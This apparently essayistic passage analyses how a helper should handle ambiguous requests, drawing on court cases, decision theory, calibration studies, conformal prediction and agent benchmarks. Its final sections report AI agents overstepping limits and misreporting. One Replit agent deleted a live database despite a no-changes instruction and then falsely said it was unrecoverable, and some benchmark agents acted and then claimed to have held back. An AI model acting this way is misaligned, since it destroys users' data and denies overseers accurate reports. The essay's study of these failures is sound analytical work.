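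The letter had two plausible readings once the Dunlaps paid early. Gardenhire might have meant Feldman to have his share of the money whenever it came in. After all, he had accepted that he might never receive any of the later payments. Or he might have meant her to have only a monthly sum for child support, which would stop if the children no longer depended on her. The letter refers throughout to monthly payments, and child support is normally monthly.

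The trial court found for the company, and the Arizona Court of Appeals reversed. The judges reasoned that the monthly nature of child support, the possibility that Gardenhire would never receive anything, the buyers' right to pay early, and the early payment itself together made his intention ambiguous. They accepted the general rule that protects a helper who misreads an ambiguous instruction in good faith. But under section 44 of the earlier Restatement (Second), which they quoted, the rule doesn't ordinarily cover a helper who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations". Such a helper has to contact the speaker and get clearer instructions. Phoenix Title had a duty to do this before paying out the money, but didn't.

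The judges never decided what Gardenhire had meant, because they didn't need to. Even if there was an 80% chance that he wanted Feldman paid the lump sum, the company would have been wrong to pay it without asking, since the other reading was plainly possible. The judges also didn't compare the consequences of asking and paying, but that comparison supports their decision. If he had wanted her to have the lump sum, a letter to South Carolina would have delayed it by a week or two. If he hadn't, the company had given away money in a single payment that he could otherwise have stopped it from paying.

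The decision also counts against the argument from authority, because the law required a temporary step that the speaker hadn't asked for. Gardenhire's letter didn't tell the company to hold back a large sum while it made enquiries, but the company should have done so.

English judges have likewise told banks to pause when an employee or partner giving an order may be stealing from the customer, even if theft is not probable. One appeal judge said in 1989 that the question was whether a reasonable banker would see "a serious or real possibility, albeit not amounting to a probability", of fraud on the customer. As with the signed reports, the less probable explanation can determine what to do.

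None of this gives the office helper general permission to move files. If the speaker is at her desk, the helper should ask her, following the courts' approach, and moving files to the folder would be a poor excuse for not asking. The move is easier to defend when she can't be reached and something has to be done before she returns. If nothing has to be done by then, a helper that wants to stay clearly within its authority can delete the drafts and leave the signed reports where they are.

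### When the words point away from the likely meaning

In *From the Bottom Up*, the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt (1997) used simple requests between people to examine how far doing the job well depends on what the speaker meant. In one example, Georgia leaves her housekeeper a note to buy soup meat on Monday. They usually shop on Tuesday, and Georgia often writes down the wrong day. The housekeeper can't reach Georgia, and thinks it 55% likely that she meant Tuesday and 45% likely that she meant Monday.

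Greenawalt thinks the housekeeper may do best to go on Monday. Georgia was responsible for writing down the right day. If the housekeeper goes on Monday and Georgia meant Tuesday, Georgia will see that the mistake was her own. If the housekeeper goes on Tuesday and Georgia meant Monday, as she wrote, Georgia will probably be annoyed, because people tend to underestimate how often they make mistakes and dislike hearing about them. If the housekeeper's credence is 0.55 that Georgia meant Tuesday and 0.45 that she meant Monday, going on Monday is better whenever wrongly correcting Georgia is more than about 1.22 times (0.55 ÷ 0.45) as bad as wrongly taking her at her word.

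Greenawalt, starting from ordinary examples rather than decision theory, also concludes that it can be wisest to act on the less probable of two intentions. In his example this means following the literal words, but in the office it means doing whatever causes less damage, so a helper can't turn either into a general rule.

The housekeeper may give some weight to Georgia's possible annoyance, because they both benefit from getting on well. But a housekeeper who knew that going on Monday would ruin an important dinner, and went anyway to avoid blame, would be wrongly putting self-protection ahead of Georgia's interests. Greenawalt accepts that when a request is very important, the best way to serve Georgia may be to risk making her angry. He also thinks that a helper who will never see the speaker again may have more reason to follow the speaker's likely intention.

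Another of Greenawalt's examples shows that an action can fall outside a request without disobeying it. A basketball coach whose team is three points ahead with 24 seconds left tells the players, "Don't shoot; run out the clock." One player, Cheryl, is then unguarded under the basket, with a shot she almost never misses. Shooting would be disobedient if the coach meant no shots at all, but not if the coach wasn't talking about shots that easy. In the second case, on Greenawalt's account, she wouldn't be carrying out the instruction either, but just doing what players normally do.

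Cheryl's permission to take easy shots comes from being a player. This is a problem for the first two premises, which together assume that all of a helper's authority comes from the request. An office manager who reorganises the shared files every month already has permission to move them, but someone on their first day probably doesn't. So the same action can be within one helper's authority and outside another's, even when the speaker uses the same words to both.

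How much discretion a helper has also depends on whether the helper or the person asking knows more about the job. Greenawalt once spent a summer looking after clay tennis courts under a professional, and neither of them thought his opinion should count for anything. People who employ a tutor or a gardener often expect that person's judgment to count. If the shop Georgia named has burned down, the housekeeper has to go somewhere else. If the housekeeper knows more about meat than Georgia does and usually chooses the shop, Georgia's probable preference between the remaining shops needn't decide where the housekeeper goes. Greenawalt thinks such a preference can carry some weight without being either a binding order or mere advice.

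### Robots that overrule their orders

If a helper can depart from the speaker's words to serve the speaker better, why should it ever simply obey? *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses them as evidence of what the person wants.

In their model, a person orders one action at each step, and the robot either does it or does something else. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing:

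chance of an order ∝ exp(value of the ordered action to the person ÷ *t*)

The number *t* represents how prone to mistakes the person is. If *t* is close to zero, the person nearly always orders the best action, and if it is very large, the orders are almost random. The robot infers from all the orders so far what the person probably cares about, then takes the action with the highest expected value.

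If its model of the person is right, this robot can never do worse on average than the obedient one, because it can always obey and does something else only when it expects that to be better. It behaves exactly like the obedient robot only if the person always orders the best action, and it has to disobey sometimes to do better than that robot. In the long run it gains most from people who make many mistakes, though it learns more slowly from them because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

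The result depends heavily on the robot having the right model of what the person cares about. In one set of simulations, Milli and colleagues left some of those things out of the model. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than if it had followed every order. When they added irrelevant things to the model instead, the robot obeyed more often than one with the correct model and still did better than one that followed every order.

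A helper who overlooks one of a person's reasons could mistake correct orders for errors. Suppose Georgia sends the housekeeper to an expensive shop because its owner is an old friend. A housekeeper who considers only the price and quality of the meat will conclude that Georgia keeps choosing badly, and may start going elsewhere.

The researchers found a partial safeguard. One version of the robot assumes whichever preferences would make the person's orders most likely. After a single order, this robot should nearly always agree with it, because some set of preferences would nearly always make the order sensible. So the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have agreed with each one if it had seen no others. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the robot with this check did better than the one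 without it when the model was missing something, and just as well when it wasn't.

The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This is good advice for the housekeeper at the expensive shop, but it is less useful to the office helper. The robot always knows which action the person ordered and doubts only whether the person chose well. The office helper doesn't know which of two things the speaker ordered, so it can't work out which files to delete just by resolving to obey. A helper could obey every clear request and still need to compare payoffs when a request is unclear.

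### The helper's own judgement

Choosing by expected utility may still let the helper do what it prefers while claiming to serve the speaker. The payoffs are supposed to measure how well an action serves the speaker's purposes, but the helper estimates them. A helper who thinks old files are valuable can always justify keeping them by giving deletion a low enough score.

One useful check is whether the helper would no longer choose the action if it knew for certain what the speaker meant. Moving everything to the folder passes, because the helper would have no reason to do it once it knew which files she wanted gone.

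Spending the afternoon on an index of the signed reports fails the check. On the earlier figures, it scores 13 if she wants to keep those reports, more than the 10 for doing just what she asked. A helper who was certain of the narrow reading would therefore still make the index. The index may be a good idea, but it is the helper's own, so the helper should suggest it instead of presenting it as a cautious reading of her request. The same is true of a helper who would use the folder even after she had said "everything, permanently".

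The check won't work if the helper has skewed the numbers. Greenawalt reports a variation on the basketball example, suggested by the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, in which two more points would give Cheryl a scoring record and a higher salary as a professional. She now has a reason to shoot that has nothing to do with winning, and a reason to persuade herself that the coach didn't mean to include easy shots in the instruction. Greenawalt thinks helpers can sometimes properly act on their own aims. For example, the housekeeper could choose a cousin's shop if the household was no worse off and Georgia wouldn't mind. But a purely private aim shouldn't affect what Cheryl takes the coach to have meant.

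This is a good reason to value helpers whose actions other people can predict and check. A speaker can compare what the helper did with what she said more easily than she can check a credence of 0.7 or a payoff of −100. Some people in the robot-arm experiments disliked a helper that acted independently, even though it made them faster. Other people may also be relying on the helper to do the expected thing. Greenawalt imagines a coach who shouts the number of the wrong play. Cheryl, one of the players, realises it is a slip, but her teammates don't, so she should run the play the coach called, as they will.

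The case for predictability is strongest when the request is clear. In 2018, fraudsters tricked Fiona Philipp and her husband into having Barclays transfer £700,000 of her money to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her before each payment, and she confirmed it. She later argued that the bank should have refused to pay if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The UK Supreme Court held that it had no such duty. Unless the contract provides otherwise, a bank must promptly carry out a clear and lawful instruction from a customer with money in the account, even if the payment is unwise. The Philipps lost most of their life savings, but the judges thought that regulators and Parliament should decide whether to make banks share such losses.

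Clear and ambiguous requests thus call for different treatment. Barclays knew exactly what Philipp had told it to do, so refusing would have put its judgement in place of hers. Gardenhire's instructions to Phoenix Title were ambiguous, so the company used its own judgement when it picked a reading and paid.

Predictability doesn't favour acting on the most probable reading of an ambiguous request, either. A speaker who wanted only the drafts deleted, and thought she had said so, wouldn't expect the helper to destroy the signed reports. She might have expected the helper to use the folder if it always handled deletions that way and had told her so.

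A helper can largely answer the argument from authority by telling people in advance how it handles requests. Suppose it tells everyone in the office that it keeps deleted files in a recoverable folder for 30 days unless they ask for permanent deletion. A speaker who then says "Delete the old reports" without objecting has accepted the folder as part of the job. She can still complain that the helper shouldn't have touched the signed reports, but she knows she can recover them from the folder within 30 days.

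## Unreliable probabilities, missing readings and tiny risks of disaster

A helper can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose badly, because the credences and payoffs are only estimates. An error in these estimates matters when it changes which option looks best, and many errors don't. In the office without the recoverable folder, deleting only the drafts is the better choice whenever the credence in the broad reading is below about 0.948, so a helper who gives that reading 0.7 when the evidence supports 0.5 or 0.9 still does the right thing.

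### Being 96% sure and right 85% of the time

Credences are calibrated if they match how often the helper is right. Of the readings to which a calibrated helper gives a credence of 0.96, 96% are what the speaker meant. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that someone who wants the highest expected utility, and has only calibrated probabilities to go on, can't do better than to act as if those probabilities were correct.

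Suppose a helper in the office without the folder is overconfident, and is right only 85% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.96. Since 0.96 is above the threshold, it deletes everything. In such cases, deleting everything averages 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, while deleting only the drafts would have averaged 4.9.

Too little confidence does less harm here than too much, because a helper loses 6 points by wrongly keeping the signed reports but 110 by wrongly deleting them.

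Language models tend to be overconfident, which is the more dangerous error. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models from three families all overestimated their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks, though newer Claude models did so less than older ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model estimated its success rate at 77% just after finishing its tasks, but the actual rate was 22%.

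These are estimates of success at a task, and a program can understand a request correctly and still fail at the task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) came closer to measuring confidence in a reading of the request. Programs gave one number for confidence in their next action and another, from 0 to 1, for how much the request left open. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks and told the programs to ask for clarification when the second number reached 0.5. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete household tasks but only 11% of the incomplete shopping tasks. Its confidence in its actions was too high in every test, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points.

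A good estimate is also useless if the model doesn't act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11 (about 91%) sure. But the models answered almost everything, even with a penalty of 100. The researchers calculated that if a simple program had applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten models would have lost less on very difficult exam questions. They would still have done worse than by declining every question, which wouldn't happen on average if their stated confidence were calibrated.

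At least one model does act on its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B declined questions more often when it was less confident or when the researchers set a higher confidence threshold for answering, though it gave its own confidence too little weight. The researchers told Gemma the threshold, whereas the models in the other experiment had to infer it from the penalty, which may explain the difference. Results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the probabilities a model assigns to its words can be well calibrated when the confidence it states isn't, or the reverse.

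The best way to correct miscalibration is to keep a record of how often the helper is right. If it has been right 85% of the time when it said 0.96, it should use 0.85. When the threshold is high, the record must cover many cases. A helper that is right 94.8% of the time would still get 57 requests in a row right about one time in twenty, so even 57 successes are only fairly good evidence that a helper's accuracy is above the threshold. Few offices can supply such a record for permanent deletions. It is easier to find an action that doesn't need an exact credence, such as moving the files to the folder, which is the best choice for any credence between about 0.444 and 0.991.

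### Readings missing from the list

The credences of 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1, which leaves no probability for any other reading. But the speaker who said "Delete the old reports" may have meant the outdated weekly reports that a program still emails to everyone, in which case she didn't want the helper to delete any files. Expected utilities calculated from the two listed readings don't take into account how good each action would be if neither reading is right.

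A helper can reserve some probability for "something else", meaning a reading it hasn't thought of, and scale down the probabilities of the other readings. It can't know how good each action would be under such a reading, but it can guess roughly, because destroying things is usually worse than moving them. Suppose the helper reserves 10%.

| | Expected utility on the listed readings | Guessed payoff if she meant something else | Expected utility with 10% reserved |
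|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete everything | −23 | −100 | −30.7 |
| Delete only the drafts | 5.8 | −20 | 3.2 |
| Move everything to the folder | 8.1 | −5 | 6.8 |

The order stays the same here, but a much smaller reserve can change it near a threshold. In the office without the folder, a helper with credences of 0.96 and 0.04 should delete everything. If it reserves 2% for something else, deleting everything falls to about 3.5, and deleting only the drafts is better, at about 3.8.

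To decide how much to reserve, the helper could ask 20 colleagues separately what they think the request means. Suppose 13 say everything, 5 say the drafts and 2 each suggest something nobody else mentioned. Good–Turing estimation estimates the chance that the next answer will be new as the share of answers that came up exactly once, here 2 out of 20. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, use this idea to estimate how likely it is that a language model has not yet produced the right answer. Their program keeps sampling answers as long as another one is likely enough to help.

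The estimate is about what the next colleague will say, and colleagues can all miss the same reading, as can repeated answers from one model. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that a question may have several valid answers when a particular model can produce only some of them, and that model then has no alternative it can act on.

It can help to list what the speaker might want before considering what to do. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy give the example of someone who tells a robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If every movement the robot has generated uses the right-hand hole, a model that only compares the movements will confidently pick one. Yuan and colleagues instead had the model list possible intentions with a probability for each, then evaluate the movements under each intention. The list includes the possibility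 that the person may be left-handed, so the option "none of the above" gets some probability. In their tests, this produced better-calibrated probabilities than asking the model directly.

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list several readings of an ambiguous request in one reply, with an answer for each. They rewarded the models for covering all the valid answers, and for not inventing alternatives when a request was clear.

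A clarifying question can also fail if it leaves out the reading the speaker meant. If she is asked "Everything, or only the drafts?", she may pick whichever is closer to what she meant. An open question such as "Which reports do you mean?" gives her more chance to mention the weekly emails.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Some engineers avoid relying on a model's probabilities by using conformal prediction, which checks how the model's past scores compared with the right answers. The method produces a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 85% of the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots.

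1. A language model writes four possible next steps for the robot. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
3. The system compares the scores with a cut-off, which the researchers set using 400 earlier situations where they knew the right answer.
4. If only one option reaches the cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several do, it asks a person to choose.

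Suppose, for example, that the system has 19 past requests and needs a set that contains the right option 90% of the time. It takes the score the model gave the right option for each past request, and uses the second-lowest of these 19 scores as the cut-off. If the new request comes from the same mixture as the old ones, its right option's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It misses the cut-off only if it ranks last or second-last, a 2 in 20 chance.

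This argument doesn't require the scores to be calibrated. A poor model gets a lower cut-off, which lets in more options and makes the robot ask more often. In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, Ren and colleagues' robot arrived at an acceptable plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. In a test without the physical robot, the system using an older model, GPT-3.5, also reached 87% but asked for help in 86% of trials.

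The fifth option lets the guarantee cover missing readings as well. If it is in the set and the right step isn't among the other four, the person can tell the robot what to do. Noorani and colleagues use a similar label, "Everything Else", for all the answers a model hasn't produced. A set with this label is certain to contain the right answer, but the label doesn't identify that answer, so they try to use it as rarely as possible.

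### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the earlier ones and the person helping always answers correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises the second assumption because it leaves no reason to make questions easy to answer. The guarantee covers choosing the step but not carrying it out, and the kitchen robot completed only about three-quarters of its tasks.

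The rate is an average over many requests. Hullman, Wu and colleagues warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that people sometimes mistake it for the chance of being right in a particular case. If four requests in five were easy, a system could achieve 85% overall by including the right option for 95% of easy requests and 45% of difficult ones. Engineers can set separate cut-offs for particular kinds of request, such as permanent deletions, but they then need more past examples of each kind.

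The guarantee also doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and the model scores the broad reading 0.85, the narrow one 0.10 and "an option not listed here" 0.05. Only the broad reading reaches the cut-off, so the system would permanently delete everything without asking. If those scores are calibrated, deleting everything has an expected utility of about −6.5. The system could still meet its 90% target if most of its mistakes destroyed signed reports, because destroying a signed report and fetching the wrong soft drink each count as one mistake.

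In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) tested KnowNo on household tasks with an 85% target. KnowNo's set of options contained what the person wanted 84.5% of the time, but the system asked unnecessary questions about 51.3% of the clear tasks, and 7% of its sets included something unsafe. Liang and colleagues then had the model study explanations of similar past cases before scoring the options, which cut unnecessary questions to 6.4% and unsafe sets to 3%. With the same explanations but no conformal prediction, the model did better still, with a 96.5% success rate and no unnecessary questions, but it had no guarantee. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes how to reduce questions by training the model to produce smaller sets.

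Kiyani and colleagues do take payoffs into account. They show that sets of options suit someone who wants to be, say, 95% sure of getting at least a certain payoff. Their best policy is to pick the action with the highest worst-case payoff over a well-chosen set. This aim can be less cautious than it sounds. If the broad reading has a credence of 0.96, a helper with this aim can leave the narrow reading out of the set and permanently delete everything, which has a 96% chance of scoring 10. Moving the files has the higher expected utility, 8.88 against 5.6, but this helper would delete everything even if the loss in the other 4% of cases were 20,000 instead of 100.

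### A one-in-a-thousand disaster

Expected utility has the opposite problem, because a very unlikely loss can decide everything if it is large enough. Suppose the helper thinks of one more reading and gives it a credence of 0.001. The speaker may have meant the old reports on her own laptop, knowing that a factory's safety system reads some of the signed reports from the shared drive. If the helper moves those, the system will fail, with a payoff of −20,000. The expected utility of moving everything falls from 8.1 to

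0.999 × 8.1 + 0.001 × (−20,000) = −11.9

Deleting only the drafts doesn't affect the safety system. If this action scores 0 on the new reading, its expected utility is still about 5.8, so it is now the better one. The table compares some ways of responding.

| Response | Moving everything | Deleting only the drafts | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the arithmetic | −11.9 | 5.8 | Delete only the drafts |
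| Treat no loss as worse than 1,000 | 7.1 | 5.8 | Move everything |
| Ignore credences below 0.002 | 8.1 | 5.8 | Move everything |

The helper should follow the calculation if it has good reason to believe the numbers. Suppose records show that one office in a thousand has such a safety system. If a thousand helpers each move the files in a different office, they gain 2.3 points in each of 999 offices, about 2,300 in total, but cause a disaster that loses 20,000 points in the other. People buy fire insurance for a similar reason, since a fire is unlikely but would be very costly.

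But the helper may have only imagined the safety system, which makes it hard to defend a credence of 0.001 over 0.0001. At 0.0001, moving everything is the better action again. The helper could also imagine the opposite danger, that a program will publish everything on the shared drive tonight and the speaker wants the signed reports gone before then. If this danger also has a credence of 0.001, and leaving the reports there would have a payoff of −20,000, the two dangers cancel out and moving everything is better by about 2.3 points, as before. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny chances of enormous outcomes override everything else. Anyone can manipulate a helper who reasons this way by describing a larger disaster.

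Capping the losses stops this, but the cap needs a justification. Any cap below about 2,300 makes moving the files the better action here. A cap is justified if the safety system has a backup that limits the damage, because the capped loss is then a more accurate payoff. But if the helper picks 1,000 because it gives a sensible answer, it will also treat an accident that injures one person the same as one that injures fifty if both losses exceed the cap.

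Ignoring small credences has a different weakness, which is that the helper can divide a 1% risk into twenty risks of 0.05%, each small enough to ignore. Small risks also add up over time, so a helper that ignores an independent one-in-a-thousand risk on each of a thousand requests has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A cut-off is safer if the helper first groups all the readings that lead to the same loss and counts the risk over all the occasions on which it will act this way.

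It is often better to find out whether the danger is real. The answer to "Does anything else use these files?" will almost certainly be no, but asking is still worth about 2.3 points because the helper can then move the files safely. The helper might also check which programs have opened them recently. If it can't do either, it should look for a specific reason to take the danger seriously. A log entry showing that the factory opened a signed report last month is a good reason to leave the signed reports alone. Being able to imagine a safety system that uses them is not enough, because the helper can also imagine a danger in leaving them. If the helper is unsure whether its reason is good enough, it can delete only the drafts, which in this example loses only 2.3 points.

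### Putting different wishes on one scale

The payoff table also assumes that the helper can compare numbers in different columns. The speaker wants the signed reports gone if the broad reading is true, but wants to keep them if the narrow one is. The helper has to judge how the −100 in one column compares with the 10 in the other.

A natural mistake is to score the actions separately under each reading, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If the helper does this in the office without the folder, counting doing nothing as one of the actions, the result changes.

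| | Broad reading true | Narrow reading true | Expected score (credences 0.7 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete everything | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Delete only the drafts | 0.4 | 1 | 0.58 |

Deleting everything now looks better. The new scale keeps the order of the actions within each column but no longer reflects how much worse one mistake is than the other. Doubling all the payoffs under one reading affects the choice in the same way as doubling the odds of that reading, so a helper who gets the scale wrong may do as badly as one who gets the credences wrong.

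With one speaker, the helper can usually put the losses on a common scale, because both readings are guesses about the same person, who has to make such trade-offs herself. If keeping the signed reports by mistake would take her an hour to put right, and that hour is the loss of 6, then the loss of 110 from destroying them is equivalent to about 18 hours of extra work. The helper can ask her whether that sounds right, or look at how much she has spent on protecting similar files.

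There is no such person to help us compare rival moral theories. Suppose you are unsure whether morality is about making people happy or respecting their rights, and you could make many people slightly happier by breaking a promise. To weigh the theories by expected utility, you would need to know how much added happiness matters as much as keeping one promise. But the first theory gives the promise no importance of its own, and the second may not measure anything in units of happiness. Some philosophers propose rescaling the theories so that their values all have the same spread. This may be fair when nothing else connects the theories, but a helper that did the same with the two readings would ignore what it knows about the speaker.

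The comparison is harder when the readings involve different people's wishes. If a manager says "Make the office warmer for them" and "them" could mean either of two teams, the helper may have to compare one team's comfort with the other's. The manager can decide how much each team's comfort should count for this request, even if nobody can say which team feels the cold more.

### Ranges and rules of thumb

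A helper who can't honestly give a single probability can use a range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. In the earlier umbrella example, Rich explains that Elvis might know the chance of rain is exactly 0.4 if he has checked a reliable weather site. If he has only looked at the clouds, he may know only that it is between 0.35 and 0.45.

The umbrella costs 20, and going without it has an expected cost of between about 17.5 and 22.5, so Elvis's range doesn't settle what he should do. He needs another rule. For example, he could choose the option with the lower worst expected cost, which is the umbrella.

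In the office case, a range of credences is often enough to choose an action. If the helper's credence in the broad reading is anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, the best action is to move everything to the folder, or to delete only the drafts if there is no folder. A range leaves the choice open only if it includes a threshold at which the best action changes, as a range of 0.90 to 0.97 would without the folder. The helper then knows that more evidence about the speaker could be worth having. But the ends of the range are also estimates, and a helper who is bad at estimating a single credence may be no better at estimating a range.

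A rule of thumb, such as "Never delete anything permanently unless the speaker has confirmed it," needs no credences, so it can beat the calculation when the helper's estimates are poor. Suppose the office has no folder and the speaker can't be reached. In half of the requests the evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in the broad reading, and in the other half 0.99. A helper who can tell these apart deletes only the drafts in the first half and everything in the second, for an average of 7.35. A helper who follows the rule deletes only the drafts every time and averages 4.93. But confusing the two kinds of request lowers the first helper's average sharply, mainly because it then deletes signed reports at a credence of only 0.7. If it mistakes each kind for the other more than about one time in seven, it would do better to follow the rule.

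A better rule can remove the need to tell them apart. If the office sets up the folder, a helper who always moves everything averages about 8.5, as much as one who knows the exact credence each time. The person who writes the rule still has to think about credences and payoffs, but can do it once, with time to consult others and review past mistakes. The helper then has fewer chances to adjust the numbers to suit itself.

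Rules go wrong when the situation changes. Moving medical records to a folder that everyone can open is a mistake, even if the rule has worked well for other files. A helper can follow the rule for ordinary files and go back to comparing outcomes when it notices something the rule's author probably didn't have in mind.

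## What AI agents do with ambiguous requests and what developers ask of them

An office can rely on its staff to notice when a rule about deleting files doesn't fit, but companies that develop language models have to write rules for assistants that take requests from millions of strangers. Many of these assistants are now agents, which can send emails, move money and delete files as well as answer questions. Researchers have started to test what agents do when a request is unclear or when there is another reason not to carry it out.

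### Testing when agents stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete the first task in each pair. The second differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the records that makes it wrong to go ahead, so the agent should refuse or ask a question.

Some changes are visible before the agent starts: a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, contradictory demands, unusually high stakes or a missing tool. The agent discovers others only while working, when a tool fails, two records conflict or a new risk appears.

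An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. Acting at random can't score more than 25%. In about half the pairs, the job involves changing something, such as sending an email. A program checks whether the agent took the critical action, another language model judges its final message, and both checks must show that the agent made the right choice. In the other pairs, the agent only has to report something, so only the final message is judged.

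| Model | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Both right | Both right, ambiguous instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 28.1% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% | about 39% |

GLM-5 had the best score on ambiguous instructions, at 53.3%. Each model attempted roughly 30 pairs with such instructions once, so GLM-5 led Opus 4.7 by about one pair.

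The top two models have almost the same overall score but make different mistakes. Which is the better helper depends on the payoffs. If the two kinds of task were equally common, Opus would do better as soon as wrongly acting was slightly worse than wrongly stopping. If only one request in twenty had something wrong with it, wrongly acting would have to be about 20 times as bad. (This treats every failure to stop properly as a wrong action, though in some cases the agent just halted without explaining why.)

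The agents hardly seemed to take the stakes into account. The judge classed 63.0% of their responses as refusals or questions when the job involved changing something, and 62.0% when it only involved a report. An agent that always stopped when it should would also show no difference, but these agents made many mistakes, and ideally they would make fewer where a mistake does more damage.

Liu and colleagues sorted the results of the tasks in which the agent should have stopped:

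- In 59.9% of runs, the agent stopped and said so.
- In 17.8%, it didn't take the action but never told the user that anything was wrong.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong.
- In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have held back.

One request was to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. The order of the steps matters more here than the interpretation, because an agent that had looked for a new flight first could have noticed the problem while the traveller still had a seat.

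Agents often went ahead even when they had evidence of a problem. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, it had already appeared in a tool's output. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and then reproduced the protected content. Better evidence about what the speaker meant wouldn't have prevented this kind of failure.

Greater ability doesn't reliably help either. A model that could do the first task of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the second. Newer Claude and Gemini models were more likely than their predecessors to stop when they should, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping. This fits the REVOIR experiments, in which GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions when it reasoned more.

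The test mainly measures whether agents choose the right act. The judge looks for a message that suits the problem, so an agent has to recognise roughly what is wrong, but it doesn't have to say which readings it considered or how likely each one is. The test also counts only refusing or asking as correct. A helper that moved the old reports to a recoverable folder and told the speaker would probably fail, even though this can be the best thing to do, so the scores may be too low for agents that hedge well.

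### Asking too little

In conversation, the choice is often between asking and answering. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on this choice with 6,120 dialogues. Each begins with an unclear request, which the model asks about. A simulated user then gives a precise, vague, off-topic, inconsistent or false reply, or refuses to explain. The model should normally answer the request after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again otherwise.

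The models tended to answer too soon, and did worse as the conversations got longer. But the researchers' labels don't depend on how serious a mistake would be. For example, they count "Recommend a good movie" as unclear because the speaker hasn't explained what counts as good. Naming three very different films would take less of the speaker's time than a round of questions, so some of the early answers may have been sensible.

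Luo and colleagues also built an assistant that separates interpreting a request from deciding how to respond. One component identifies what is unclear, another estimates what sort of speaker made the request, a third tracks what is still unresolved, and a fourth decides whether to ask or answer. They report that this assistant did substantially better than the models on their own.

Liu and colleagues describe FixedBench, a test of whether coding agents leave a program alone when told to repair a fault that somebody has already repaired. The request has only one sensible reading, so the test measures the decision to act more directly than tests with ambiguous requests do. An agent that changes the code has either mistaken the state of the program or noticed the repair and gone ahead anyway.

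| Test | Does it score finding the right reading? | Which choice does it score? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentAbstain | Only indirectly, through the final message | Acting, or refusing or asking |
| ClarifyMT-Bench | No | Answering or asking |
| FixedBench | No, the request is clear | Changing the code or leaving it alone |

The experiments with the puzzle assistant CLIPS were more informative in this respect because they separately scored its guess about the person's goal and its choice of action. Without both scores, a developer can't tell whether an agent that deletes the wrong files needs to interpret requests better or act more cautiously.

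### Three accidents

The 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). It classes this as misunderstanding the task, and lists mistakes in carrying out a correctly understood task as a separate risk. Several well-known accidents that at first look like the desktop example had other causes.

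In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an AI agent from Replit had deleted his project's live database after he told it to make no more changes. The instruction was clear, so a better estimate of what he meant would not have prevented this. The agent then told him, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data.

In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed and the agent didn't detect the failure. When it tried to move the files into the missing folder, the computer gave each of them the same new name, so each file overwrote the one before. The agent had interpreted the request correctly but was wrong about what was on his disk.

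In September 2026, an agent accidentally deleted about 48,000 files, reportedly in part because of a mistake about folder links, which make the contents of one folder appear inside another. Someone who deletes files through such a link may destroy the originals while thinking they are removing something else. An agent can interpret "delete this folder" correctly and still be wrong about what the folder contains.

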